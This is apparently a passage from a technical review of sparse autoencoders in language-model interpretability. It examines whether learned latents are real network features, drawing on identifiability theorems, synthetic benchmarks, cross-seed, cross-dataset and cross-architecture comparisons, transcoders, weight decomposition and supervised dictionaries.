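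The two readings predict different patterns of nesting. If broad and narrow latents are related like genus and species, each narrow latent should fall within one broad latent, and the narrow latents within a broad one should together cover it. If changing the dictionary size only redraws arbitrary boundaries, narrow latents should often overlap more than one broad latent, and gaps in coverage should appear for reasons unrelated to the network.

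Some splits fit the genus and species reading well. The three base64 latents together covered the inputs of the original one. Chanin and colleagues found an SAE that had replaced "starts with L" with separate latents for the capital and lowercase letter, which they considered harmless. Absorption fits the artifact reading better. No natural classification has a category for words that start with S except "short", and the sparsity penalty fully explains the gap. But only the latent's activation pattern is an artifact here, because its direction agrees with the probe's and Gemma uses that direction even for "short".

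Nesting is weaker evidence for real parts than it may seem, because arbitrary pieces also nest. Each of Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons contains two eighths, but neither the quarters nor the eighths are real parts. Nesting is also easy to find by accident. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", that was also weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. The usual test checks only whether the narrow latent activates without the broad one, so it would wrongly treat the party latent as a child of the time latent. A latent active on 20 percent of all tokens passes this test as the parent of almost any other latent. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the directions of both latents to align with a probe for the narrower concept. In their SAE, activation nests by design, so only the alignment requirement provides evidence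 about the network.

Latents that combine several smaller ones are harder to fit into a hierarchy. "Blue square" falls under both "blue" and "square", so it has two parents. Bussmann and colleagues had the same problem when they drew family trees of latents across dictionary sizes. Some latents had several parents, and the drawings show only the closest one. Having several parents rules out a single tree, but it doesn't count against "blue" or "square", since real categories often overlap, as "bird" and "nocturnal animal" do for owls.

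The "blue square" latent is a doubtful candidate for a real part of the layer that the SAE describes. Even if a later neuron responds only to blue squares, it could do so by adding the color and shape signals and activating when the total is high enough. The combination would then exist in that neuron but not in the layer. A combined latent is a better candidate if its direction has a component that the directions of the features it combines lack, and the network uses that component.

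Groups of related latents may be more robust than their members. Zhang and colleagues first planned to test individual latents in public SAEs for Pythia 160M, but found that the size of each family dominated the scores. They then compared whole families of words, such as a category and its members, and found the pattern their theory predicts. This pattern held in families they had set aside for testing, and mostly disappeared when they replaced the true members with words from other families. Pushing the activations along a family's general direction made the model more likely to name the category, but pushing along a member's direction had the same typical effect. The experiment therefore supports treating a family's subspace as something the model uses, but it doesn't show whether the broad latent or the narrow ones are the better way to divide it.

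## Mathematics and synthetic data with a known answer

Mathematicians and experimenters can start from known features, whereas studies of seeds and dictionary sizes mostly compare SAEs with one another. Mathematicians assume that each activation is a sum of a few features and work out whether the activations determine those features. Experimenters generate artificial activations from features they choose and check how many an SAE recovers.

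### When the data determine the features

Most of this work uses the same model, which Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, write as

X = H V

Each row of X is an activation, each row of V is a feature's direction, and H records how strongly each feature is present in each activation. An SAE receives only X. Renumbering the features leaves X unchanged, and so does doubling the length of a feature's direction while halving its strengths in H. These ambiguities are harmless, but feature splitting creates a more troublesome one.

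Sparsity can rule out many other alternatives. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, review several theorems about this, including one that David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 for a dictionary that is already known. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity between any two of its directions, ignoring sign. If a code for some activation uses k directions, and

k < ½ (1 + 1/μ)

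then every other code for that activation uses more. In the earlier dictionary of two axes and their diagonal, μ is 0.707 and the limit is 1.2. The theorem therefore covers the code that uses only the diagonal, but not the one that uses both axes.

The limit is very strict for large dictionaries. Any arrangement of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions includes a pair with a similarity of at least 0.035, so the theorem cannot cover codes with more than 14 active latents. SAEs trained on GPT-2 usually have 32 or more. The theorem cannot prove that their codes are unique, but they may still be, because the limit is set for the worst case and most activations are easier.

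An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. Early theorems about that problem often assumed that there were only as many features as dimensions, or that the features occurred in a particular random pattern. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that one linear identifiability theorem has the same restriction on dimensions, which excludes superposition altogether. Chen and colleagues' theorem allows more features than dimensions and does not require anyone to know the number of features in advance. Besides requiring that features never have negative strengths, it has four main conditions:

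| Condition | What it requires | How real activations may break it |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Each activation contains at most a small, fixed number of features | SAEs for language models often have dozens or hundreds of active latents |
| Strength | A feature has appreciable strength, on average, when it is present | Some features may be faint on most inputs |
| Low co-occurrence | No two features appear together often | General features accompany specific ones, and some features are common everywhere |
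| Incoherence | All directions are close to perpendicular | Related features seem to have similar directions |

If two decompositions of the same data both meet these conditions, either they have the same features or one splits the other's features more finely. The smallest decomposition is therefore unique apart from order and scale. The match is approximate. Its error vanishes as the number of features grows, but the theorem does not give the error for a dictionary of any particular size.

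Of the conditions, language probably breaks the one on co-occurrence most badly. The share of activations containing one feature that also contain another must be far below 1/√n, where n is the number of features. For 16,384 features, 1/√n is 0.8 percent. Every token with the feature "short" also has the feature "starts with S", a share of 100 percent. Even a feature unrelated to all the others breaks the condition if it is present on 1 percent of tokens. In the earlier example of colors and shapes, a third of the blue objects are squares.

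The condition also mattered in an experiment. Chen and colleagues trained SAEs on 256 synthetic features, and the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, which is 6.25 percent for 256 features.

### Whether training finds them

Even if the data determine the features, an SAE may not find them. Chen and colleagues proved that a simplified version of one training method does find them under certain assumptions. The full method adjusts each latent's offset until the latent is active on a chosen share of inputs, instead of penalizing active latents. The simplified version keeps the offsets fixed. The proof shows that for every true feature, at least one latent comes to point almost exactly along that feature's direction. It assumes that feature directions are random, that features are about equally common, and that there are at least roughly n^1.5 latents for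 n features. For 10,000 features, that is a million latents, although far fewer were enough in simulations.

The requirement that features be about equally common matters a lot in practice. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents. The first column of results is for equally common features, and the second is for features whose frequencies varied over more than four orders of magnitude, as they seem to in real networks.

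| Type of SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

When all features were equally frequent, the BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of the 3,200, yet the three unsuccessful designs explained about 67 percent of the variance. When frequencies varied, all four designs explained about 71 percent and recovered mainly the most common features. SAEs can therefore explain similar shares of the variance while recovering very different numbers of features. TopK's success with equal frequencies also confirms that recovery is possible well outside the range of Donoho and Elad's theorem, which could cover at most five active features in this setup.

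JumpReLU latents reappeared across seeds more reliably than TopK latents on GPT-2, but JumpReLU recovered far fewer of Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic features. Although the data are too different for a direct comparison, these results are a reason not to rank SAE designs by their stability across seeds.

An SAE can learn the right directions and still output the wrong strengths. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied an SAE with the same weights in its encoder and decoder and no sparsity penalty. They derived an optimal solution in which the SAE's directions exactly match the true ones. But if three features are 120 degrees apart in a plane and have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, this SAE assigns them strengths of 0.3, 0 and 0. No method could be sure of the original strengths, because strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation.

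Cui and colleagues proved that these errors disappear, and the solution becomes unique, as features become so sparse that almost every activation contains at most one, which is a much stronger condition than ordinary sparsity. An SAE may therefore correctly identify which features a network has but not when they are present. Absorption has a similar effect, leaving a latent with the right direction but inactive on some inputs where its feature is present.

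### One subspace, no matching latents

The earlier example of two rotated pairs of axes has a counterpart in three dimensions. Suppose one SAE learns the three coordinate axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns

u₁ = (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

u₂ = (2/3, 2/3, −1/3)

u₃ = (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

The new directions have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so they span the same three-dimensional space as the axes. Because each axis has a single 1 and two 0s, its cosine similarity with a new direction is one of that direction's coordinates. The largest coordinate is 2/3, or about 0.67. At the usual threshold of 0.7, the SAEs would therefore count as having no latents in common, even though their subspaces are identical.

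The problem gets worse in higher dimensions because two sets of perpendicular directions can span the same space and be less alike. In a plane, at least one direction in the first set always has a cosine similarity of 0.707 or more with a direction in the second, ignoring sign. In 768 dimensions, the two sets can each span the whole space without any direction in one having a similarity above 0.04 with any direction in the other.

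Sparse data can favor one dictionary over the other. If many activations lie along the axes, the axis dictionary can reconstruct each with one latent. The other dictionary would need ⅔u₁ + ⅔u₂ − ⅓u₃ to reconstruct (1, 0, 0), which an SAE cannot produce because its latents are never negative. But if the activations spread evenly in all directions, the data favors neither dictionary, and the choice may depend on the random seed.

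Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether something similar could explain unstable latents. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 with generic directions and 20 that all lay in the same plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, all with strength 1. They trained TopK SAEs on these activations using several seeds.

The SAEs recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, and the matching latents reappeared in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25 percent of the time and matched the true directions poorly. But the subspaces these latents spanned were more similar across runs than expected by chance, as with the recurring subspaces in GPT-2.

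The 20 features were real in the sense that Gerasimov and colleagues had used them to generate the data. They also recovered some of these features from the SAE's errors. They took activations in which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contributions of the stable latents, and clustered what remained. The cluster centers matched the true features much better than the original latents did, so the data contained information about the individual features that the SAEs had not used.

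This method is not yet a practical remedy, because it requires knowing how many features to look for, and putting the corrected directions back into the SAE did not improve its explained variance. But it weakens the argument that an unstable latent must come from a region with no individual features, because in this model the individual features were as real as the subspace and only harder to find.

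### Concepts that form curves

For some concepts, there may be no correct set of individual directions to find. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that related values in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B often lie along a curve or surface, which they call a manifold. The days of the week form a loop, and colors form a curved surface on which hue runs in a circle. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from the typical position for Wednesday to the one for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually, so positions between the named days affect the model's predictions, at least under this intervention.

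A simplified circle of hues illustrates why this is hard for an SAE. Three latents 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, with at most two active at a time. If hues are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all three latents by the same angle changes neither the reconstruction nor the average sparsity. Infinitely many sets of three latents are therefore equally good, and none is the true set. An SAE with more latents could instead use a dozen that each cover a narrow range of hues, with the boundaries between them anywhere.

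Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent such a shape:

- In capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the subspace that contains the whole shape.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own part of the shape, and latents for different parts are rarely active together.
- In dilution, many latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the shape.

An idealized encoder provably achieves capture if the dictionary already contains a suitable group of k latents, reconstruction is good enough, and the similarity between any two directions is below 1/(2k − 1). The last condition is Donoho and Elad's limit in another form. A trained encoder may do worse.

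To test trained SAEs, Bhalla and colleagues built synthetic activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents were active at once. With fewer, they broke up the shapes, and with more, they diluted them. Five types of SAE trained on Llama mostly showed dilution. For example, some latents for calendar years responded to the last digit, and so activated once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Different types of SAE also divided up the days of the week in different ways.

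This is a good reason to expect latents to change with the seed even if the network represents the concept the same way each time. It also affects how researchers should look for groups of latents. Latents that cover neighboring parts of a curve need not have similar directions, and Bhalla and colleagues found that decoder similarity was a poor guide to which latents belonged together. A statistical model of which latents tend to activate together or exclude each other worked much better. It recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias, and one for scientific uncertainty that the researchers had not been looking for.

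A curve alone does not show what the network's variables are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that a circle can also arise when a network compresses correlated one-dimensional features into a layer. Bhalla and colleagues describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope". Their steering results support treating the days of the week as a connected group, but do not rule out separate day features with overlapping effects.

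### The wrong number of active latents

Researchers also have to choose L0, the average number of latents active on an input. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns wrong features, even on data that meet its other assumptions. Researchers often treat the choice as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, as if no value were correct.

One experiment used five perpendicular features, each present 40 percent of the time, so that two were present on average. The first feature tended to accompany the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features correctly. Another SAE started from the correct dictionary but had its L0 set to 1.8. During training, its latents for the other four features each picked up a small amount of the first feature. When the data instead made the first feature tend to be absent when the others were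 present, the latents picked up a negative amount of it.

The SAE mixes features that often occur together because it has too few active latents to represent everything in the input, and mixing them improves the reconstruction. For the same reason, an SAE limited to one latent did best with the diagonal in the earlier example of the activation (1, 1).

In a larger test with 50 features, 11 were present on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every feature. At 18 it still learned many of them, but at 5 every latent was a mixture of features. At that L0, the mixed dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, so training moves away from it. Raising L0 to the correct value later in training did not fully repair the dictionary, but lowering it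 from too high a value did work.

SAEs trained with different seeds could plausibly learn the same wrong features this way, because the mixtures follow correlations in the data, and those correlations are the same in every run. On GPT-2, TopK SAEs were more reproducible with 32 active latents than with 64. The tighter limit might remove unnecessary freedom, or it might push every run toward the same mixtures.

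Nobody knows the true L0 of a real network, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to estimate it. Mixed latents have features in common, so their decoder directions are more similar than those of pure latents. In the synthetic data, the average similarity between decoder directions was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Near that value, latents were also best at detecting labeled concepts, which is useful support because the labels did not come from an SAE. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, well under that value.

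The estimate is rough because, for some layers, the similarity hardly changes over a wide range of L0. There may also be no single correct L0, since at an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed.

### How much synthetic tests can establish

Most of these experiments use much simpler data than a language model produces. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to narrow the gap with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Their features vary in frequency and are correlated, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with its parent. None of the SAE designs they tested performed perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction. SAEs that use matching pursuit reconstructed well by exploiting the overlap between feature directions, without learning the features themselves.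 Both patterns also occur in SAEs trained on language models, which is some evidence that the synthetic data resemble real activations in relevant ways.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe the benchmark as a lower bound, because an SAE that fails on sparse sums of fixed directions, the structure SAE designers assume, is unlikely to work on a real network. This is a reasonable argument for suspicion but not a conclusive one, because synthetic data can also be harder than real activations. For example, Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 random directions into 100 dimensions, whereas a trained network might arrange its features to interfere less.

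Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence than failure, because the experimenters build in the assumption that most needs testing. Their measure of success can also be too generous. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that researchers usually count a feature as recovered if some latent has a similar enough direction, often ignoring the sign. When the sign is ignored, one latent can count as a match for two features that point in exactly opposite directions, even though it would be active for only one of them because latents cannot have negative values.

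Synthetic data are most useful for testing inferences. A single counterexample is enough to show that good reconstruction does not guarantee correct features, or that an unstable latent does not prove there was no feature to find. Synthetic data cannot show how often these inferences fail in GPT-2 or Llama.

### The giraffe problem

A thought experiment shows a serious difficulty that synthetic tests also leave out. In it, a network draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty layers use only these numbers to draw the picture. The later layers have no variable for "giraffe", only a combination of attributes that produces one.

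Suppose researchers train a large SAE on the later layers, using requests for a thousand different animals. It may well learn one latent for giraffes and another for elephants, and a still larger SAE may learn one for fat giraffes. If a giraffe has all fifty attributes at strength 1, in perpendicular directions, the attribute code needs fifty active latents and has an L1 penalty of 50λ. A single giraffe latent has a penalty of only about 7.1λ. The L1 penalty favored the diagonal latent in two dimensions for the same reason, but the difference here is much larger.

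A uniqueness theorem would not prevent this mistake, and might even support it. Each request names only one animal, so the data are extremely sparse in animals. If the animals' directions are different enough, the data meet Chen and colleagues' conditions with animals as the features, but not with attributes as the features, because the attributes are all present at once. The data could therefore have a unique sparse decomposition that is not the one the network uses.

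Defenders of SAEs can reply that a language model differs from this network because it performs a huge number of tasks but only a few at a time, so even attributes that always occur together within one task would be rare overall. A dictionary also has limited room, and fifty attribute latents would leave far more of it for other tasks than a thousand animal latents would. An SAE trained on a language model might therefore learn the attributes.

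The reply is reasonable for a small dictionary, but it weakens as the dictionary grows and has room for the animals. It also makes the answer depend on the dictionary size and the other tasks in the data, neither of which has anything to do with how the network draws a giraffe.

None of the synthetic tests above could detect the problem, because the experimenters generate activations from a list of features they count as the true ones, and no later network takes those activations as input. The drawing network has later layers, which would reveal the difference. If someone set the fifty numbers to suitable values, the network would draw a unicorn, even if no unicorn appeared in its training data and the SAE had no latent for one.

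## Changing the data, the network and the method

The giraffe latent would probably survive retraining with a new seed, because training would still favor one active latent over fifty. To show that it is an artifact, researchers need to remove this preference, or at least change the data behind it. They have tried training SAEs on other text, comparing different networks, and looking for the same features with methods other than SAEs. These tests come closer to Wimsatt's independent means of access than a new seed does, but they all keep some of the doubtful assumptions.

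### Training on different text

The LessWrong forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* compares the effect of the training text with that of other settings. Its author trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using TinyStories, a collection of simple, machine-written children's stories, and three large general datasets drawn mostly from the web. The author then counted how many latents in one SAE had a similar enough decoder direction in another.

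| What differed between the two SAEs | Latents with a match |
|---|---|
| Text: TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |
| Text: TinyStories and the Pile | 11% |
| Text: TinyStories and OpenWebText | 15% |
| Text: OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| Text: the Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| Random seed, with 12,288 latents | 55–56% |
| Type of SAE | 43–60% |
| Number of active latents | 33–56% |

Changing the text therefore reduced agreement more than any other change in the table. The true effect may be even larger, because the SAEs trained on different text started from the same seed, and any latent that hardly moved during training would still match its counterpart.

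Part of the drop is harmless, because an SAE trained on children's stories rarely receives activations from legal citations and so is unlikely to learn a latent for them. The 29 percent for the Pile and RedPajama is harder to explain this way, since both collections cover a wide range of subjects. But they cover those subjects in different proportions, which can affect whether an SAE learns "fruit" or "apple". A more informative test would compare only latents for content that is common in both collections. If those latents still differed, the training text would be affecting where the boundaries between features fall as well as which features the SAE learns.

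Cho, Oh and colleagues (*FaithfulSAE*, 2025) suspected that SAEs learn spurious latents from text unlike anything the network has learned to predict. They had each network generate text from only the marker that opens a document, then trained two SAEs on that text with different seeds. On Pythia 2.8B, the two SAEs shared 29 percent of their latents, compared with 22 percent for SAEs trained on either of two instruction-and-answer datasets and 13 percent for those trained on a third. On the smaller Pythia 1.4B, however, SAEs trained on two of the three instruction datasets shared 71 percent of their latents, the same as those trained on the network's own text.

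Contrary to the hypothesis, SAEs trained on ordinary web text from the Pile agreed more across seeds than SAEs trained on the network's own text, on all five networks compared. Cho and colleagues suggest that the generated text was not varied enough. They also counted "fake features", latents that are active on more than 10 percent of random sequences of tokens, and found fewer of them in SAEs trained on self-generated text for five of seven networks. There is reason to doubt such latents, but a latent for something present in every text, such as position, would also count as fake.

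*FaithfulSAE* compares dictionaries trained with different seeds on the same text, whereas the LessWrong post compares dictionaries trained on different texts. Dictionaries could match perfectly across seeds on each text and still differ completely between texts, so Cho and colleagues' results do not confirm the post's main finding. The two studies are also not very independent, since both come from University College London and use the same two seeds and the same layer of GPT-2.

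### Matching features across networks

Two networks have unrelated coordinates, so comparing decoder directions between them would be meaningless. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared when latents are active instead. They studied Pythia 160M, which is a transformer, and a Mamba model of similar size. Transformers use attention to look back at earlier words, while Mamba models update a running summary of the text. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 latents after every layer of both networks and ran the networks on the same million tokens. For each Pythia latent i, they recorded the highest correlation with any Mamba latent j:

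ρᵢ = maxⱼ corr(pᵢ, mⱼ)

Here pᵢ and mⱼ are the lists of the two latents' activations on the million tokens. They repeated the measurement for smaller changes to see how much of the disagreement came from the architecture.

| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia network | 0.81 |
| Two Pythia networks trained from different seeds | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
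| Neurons in Pythia and Mamba, without SAEs | Near zero |

Retraining the network lowered the average correlation by 0.05, and changing its architecture lowered it by only another 0.02. Over 30 percent of Pythia latents had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95. The comparison slightly favors Mamba, which has twice as many layers and so twice as many candidates, about 590,000 in all. But the result for neurons suggests that searching through many candidates does not by itself produce high correlations.

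Chance is therefore a less serious worry than the possibility that the agreement comes from the text. Both networks learned from the Pile, use the same tokenizer and received the same tokens during the test. Any two latents that are active on the word "the" will correlate almost perfectly, whatever the networks do with that word. Agreement between latents is thus good evidence about what the text contains, but it reveals little about how either network works. Wang and colleagues found that the closest matches were mostly latents for simple features of the text, such as single words, punctuation marks and digits. Latents with more complex triggers usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8.

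Wang and colleagues tried to correct for complexity by subtracting each latent's score against the retrained Pythia from its score against Mamba. For more than 60 percent of latents, the difference was close to zero. The subtraction does not remove the influence of the text, because the retrained Pythia learned from the same text. A stricter baseline would be each latent's best correlation with simple properties of the text that can be calculated without a network, such as the current word. Only agreement above that baseline would be evidence about the networks.

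Some of their results concern how the networks compute, not only the text they process. A latent in a given Pythia layer usually had its best match at about the same relative depth in Mamba, which suggests the two networks compute in a similar order. Both can also continue a repeated pattern, predicting B after A if B followed A earlier in the text. They share this algorithm but carry it out with different parts. Transformers such as Pythia use two attention heads, the units that move information between positions, while Mamba combines the information about A and B at the token after B, mainly in its 17th layer.

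*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) distinguishes strong universality, in which similarly trained networks develop the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they share general principles but may implement them differently. The paper reports similar relations between features in some groups of latents and clear differences in many others, and it claims only weak universality.

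A newer approach trains one SAE for several networks. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), adapters translate the activations of four language models into a common space, and a single TopK SAE with 32,768 latents is trained on the mixture. Given the same input, two models shared about 60 percent of the latents that were active in either. Since 32 latents are active at a time, about 24 of the 32 were the same. The overlap was just as high for OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE. Latents chosen at random would barely overlap, but some latents may be active so often that two models would share them even on unrelated inputs. Some of the agreement also comes from the adapters, because they translate the activations into one space before the SAE is applied. The result is good evidence that the models carry similar information, but much weaker evidence that each one divides it into these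 32,768 units.

Agreement between networks is therefore a reason to think that a latent tracks something real and that networks tend to represent it, but it does not establish that the latent is part of either network's mechanism. A missing match is even weaker evidence, because a network may well have a real feature that another lacks.

### Training on the output instead of the activations

Other methods can examine the same network on the same text. The smallest change is to keep the SAE but train it on a different objective. An end-to-end SAE learns to preserve the network's output when its reconstruction replaces the original activation. Its training therefore doesn't reward representing activity that has no effect on the output, but the method still assumes that features are sparse and correspond to fixed directions.

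*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares ordinary and end-to-end SAEs. Even the closest matches between their latents were, on average, not very similar, and some end-to-end latents resembled nothing in the ordinary SAE. The end-to-end dictionaries also differed widely from one seed to another, while the ordinary ones agreed fairly well. A third version, trained to preserve the activations in later layers as well as the output, was stable across seeds and closer to the ordinary SAE. This suggests that much of an ordinary SAE's stability comes from having to match so many activations, since many different dictionaries can preserve the output equally well.

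An end-to-end SAE may preserve the output by a route that the network never takes, so the disagreement does not show that the ordinary latents are wrong. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found signs of this with transcoders. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to reproduce a feedforward block's output from the block's input, so it imitates a computation instead of describing a state. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feedforward blocks of a small language model with transcoders trained on the model's output. One set raised the model's prediction error by only 0.18 when each transcoder received the original activations, as in training, but by about 3 when each received activations that the earlier transcoders had altered. They concluded that such transcoders learn to compensate for errors instead of imitating each block faithfully.

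Their transcoders also showed the same pattern across seeds. The average best similarity was 0.81 for transcoders trained to match each block separately and 0.44 for those trained on the output.

### Transcoders and neurons

Transcoder latents can be compared with the neurons of a feedforward block, which are already separate units because each applies a nonlinear function to its own input. SAEs on the residual stream do not allow this comparison. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders for networks in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They called a latent a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both closely matched the same neuron, usually with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7. In late layers, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but typically accounted for about half of all activations.

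They then trained pairs of TopK transcoders with different seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The percentages below follow from their counts.

| Dictionary size | Latents found with both seeds | Share of these that match a neuron | Share of neuron features found with both seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% | 94% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% | 94% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% | 94% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% | 89% |
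| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% | 91% |

In the smallest dictionary, 94 percent of the neuron features reappeared with a new seed, compared with about 9 percent of the other latents. The number of stable latents leveled off at around 22,000, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

In another test, Shabalin and Piotrowski checked whether the latents respond to small changes as the original block does. They compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the block, which record how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for the latents that correspond to neurons, and only about 0.05 for all the other latents together. The match was low overall, and nearly all of it came from the neuron latents.

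This is some of the best evidence that particular latents are real parts. The neurons' boundaries do not depend on a sparsity penalty or the choice of dictionary size, so under Campbell's test it counts as evidence when a latent's boundaries coincide with them. Researchers adopted learned dictionaries because neurons seemed to be poor units, but Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's strongest activations were about as coherent as a transcoder latent's, although its weaker ones mixed several topics.

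The evidence is weaker for latents that match no neuron, but they aren't all artifacts. To predict the translation of the Russian word for "red", Gemma activated three neurons that each responded to several things. Some transcoder latents combined two to four neurons into a unit more specific to "red". In JumpReLU transcoders, a substantial number of latents reappeared across seeds without matching a neuron. The Jacobian describes only the response to small changes, so a latent could fail the Jacobian test and still matter for larger changes.

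The latents a transcoder learns depend heavily on its starting weights, so the training objective alone does not determine them. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoder rows along neuron directions, 92 percent of latents ended up with a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11 percent under random initialization. The transcoders reached the same loss either way.

### Decomposing the weights

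All these methods begin with activations. Weight decomposition instead divides up the parameters that carry out the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrite each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u vᵀ

Each piece reads the activation along the direction v and writes its result along the direction u. Training favors sets of pieces in which only a few are needed for any given input. It also requires the network to behave normally when any combination of the unneeded pieces is removed, even the most damaging combination.

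The second requirement removes the main incentive for feature splitting. If the method replaced one piece with ten narrow variants and marked only one as needed on each input, some tests would leave several unneeded variants switched on, and their combined output would be wrong. In the four-layer language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 as they increased the capacity eightfold, while the number of latents in use in their transcoders grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

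The number of pieces was more stable than the pieces themselves. Across seeds, the average best similarity was only about 0.5 for the reading and writing directions, compared with 0.13 before training. This low similarity also weakens other evidence against splitting. Only 2.7 percent of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, but many may have had no match at all. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists, and think there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components".

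They also point out that a piece of a weight matrix is hard to compare directly with a transcoder latent. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, made the comparison indirectly. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three networks and separately trained an SAE on the matrix's output. For each weight piece, they found the latent it affected most, and a language model rated from 1 to 3 how similar in meaning the texts that activated the two were. The scores below are differences from the ratings of random pairs, so zero is chance and 2 is the highest possible score.

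| Method | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushnaq and colleagues' method | 0.31 | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Transcoder, treated as a weight decomposition | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 1.02 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

Agreement with SAEs was lowest for the method that has least in common with them. Cao and colleagues' own method learns its pieces together with a sparse dictionary of activations, so it should agree with an SAE even if both are wrong. The low scores in the first row are also hard to interpret, because the decomposition itself probably failed on Gemma and Qwen, where a language model could identify what a piece responded to barely better than chance. GPT-2 Small is the only network where the test was fair to both methods, and they did agree there, but only modestly.

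### Probes and supervised dictionaries

The methods so far either reward sparsity or use neurons, which exist only inside a feedforward block. Methods that learn from labels, such as the linear probes in Chanin and colleagues' study of absorption, do not need a sparsity penalty. Those probes supported the directions of the main first-letter latents but not the boundaries of where they activate.

High accuracy alone does not show that two methods have found the same feature. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski found the neuron that best separated text containing the phrase from other text. These neurons scored 0.988 on average, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the text that activated them most strongly almost never contained the phrase, whereas the text that most strongly activated transcoder latents contained it 76 percent of the time. The neurons scored well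 while responding mainly to something other than the phrase. Campbell and Fiske's discriminant validation is meant to catch this kind of error.

A supervised dictionary goes further than a probe because it has to reconstruct the activations. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) built one for a task in which GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. Other researchers had already traced the attention heads that do this and found that three variables matter: the name that appears once (Mary), the repeated name (John) and which of them comes first.

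Makelov and colleagues calculated a vector for each value of each variable by subtraction. The vector for Mary is the average activation on sentences where Mary is the answer, minus the average over all sentences. They then approximated every activation as

a ≈ average + v(answer) + v(repeated name) + v(order)

These vectors reproduced GPT-2's behavior well. Swapping one vector for another also changed the intended variable while leaving the others mostly unchanged. The vectors gave Makelov and colleagues a standard for judging SAEs that did not come from an SAE.

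They trained SAEs with many dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties at one attention head that uses all three variables, then looked for a latent that roughly matched each name. A latent could pass even if only a third of its activations were correct. In the best case, 85 percent of the names in the answer position had such a latent, compared with 10 percent of the repeated names. Yet removing either variable changed GPT-2's preference for the right answer by about the same amount.

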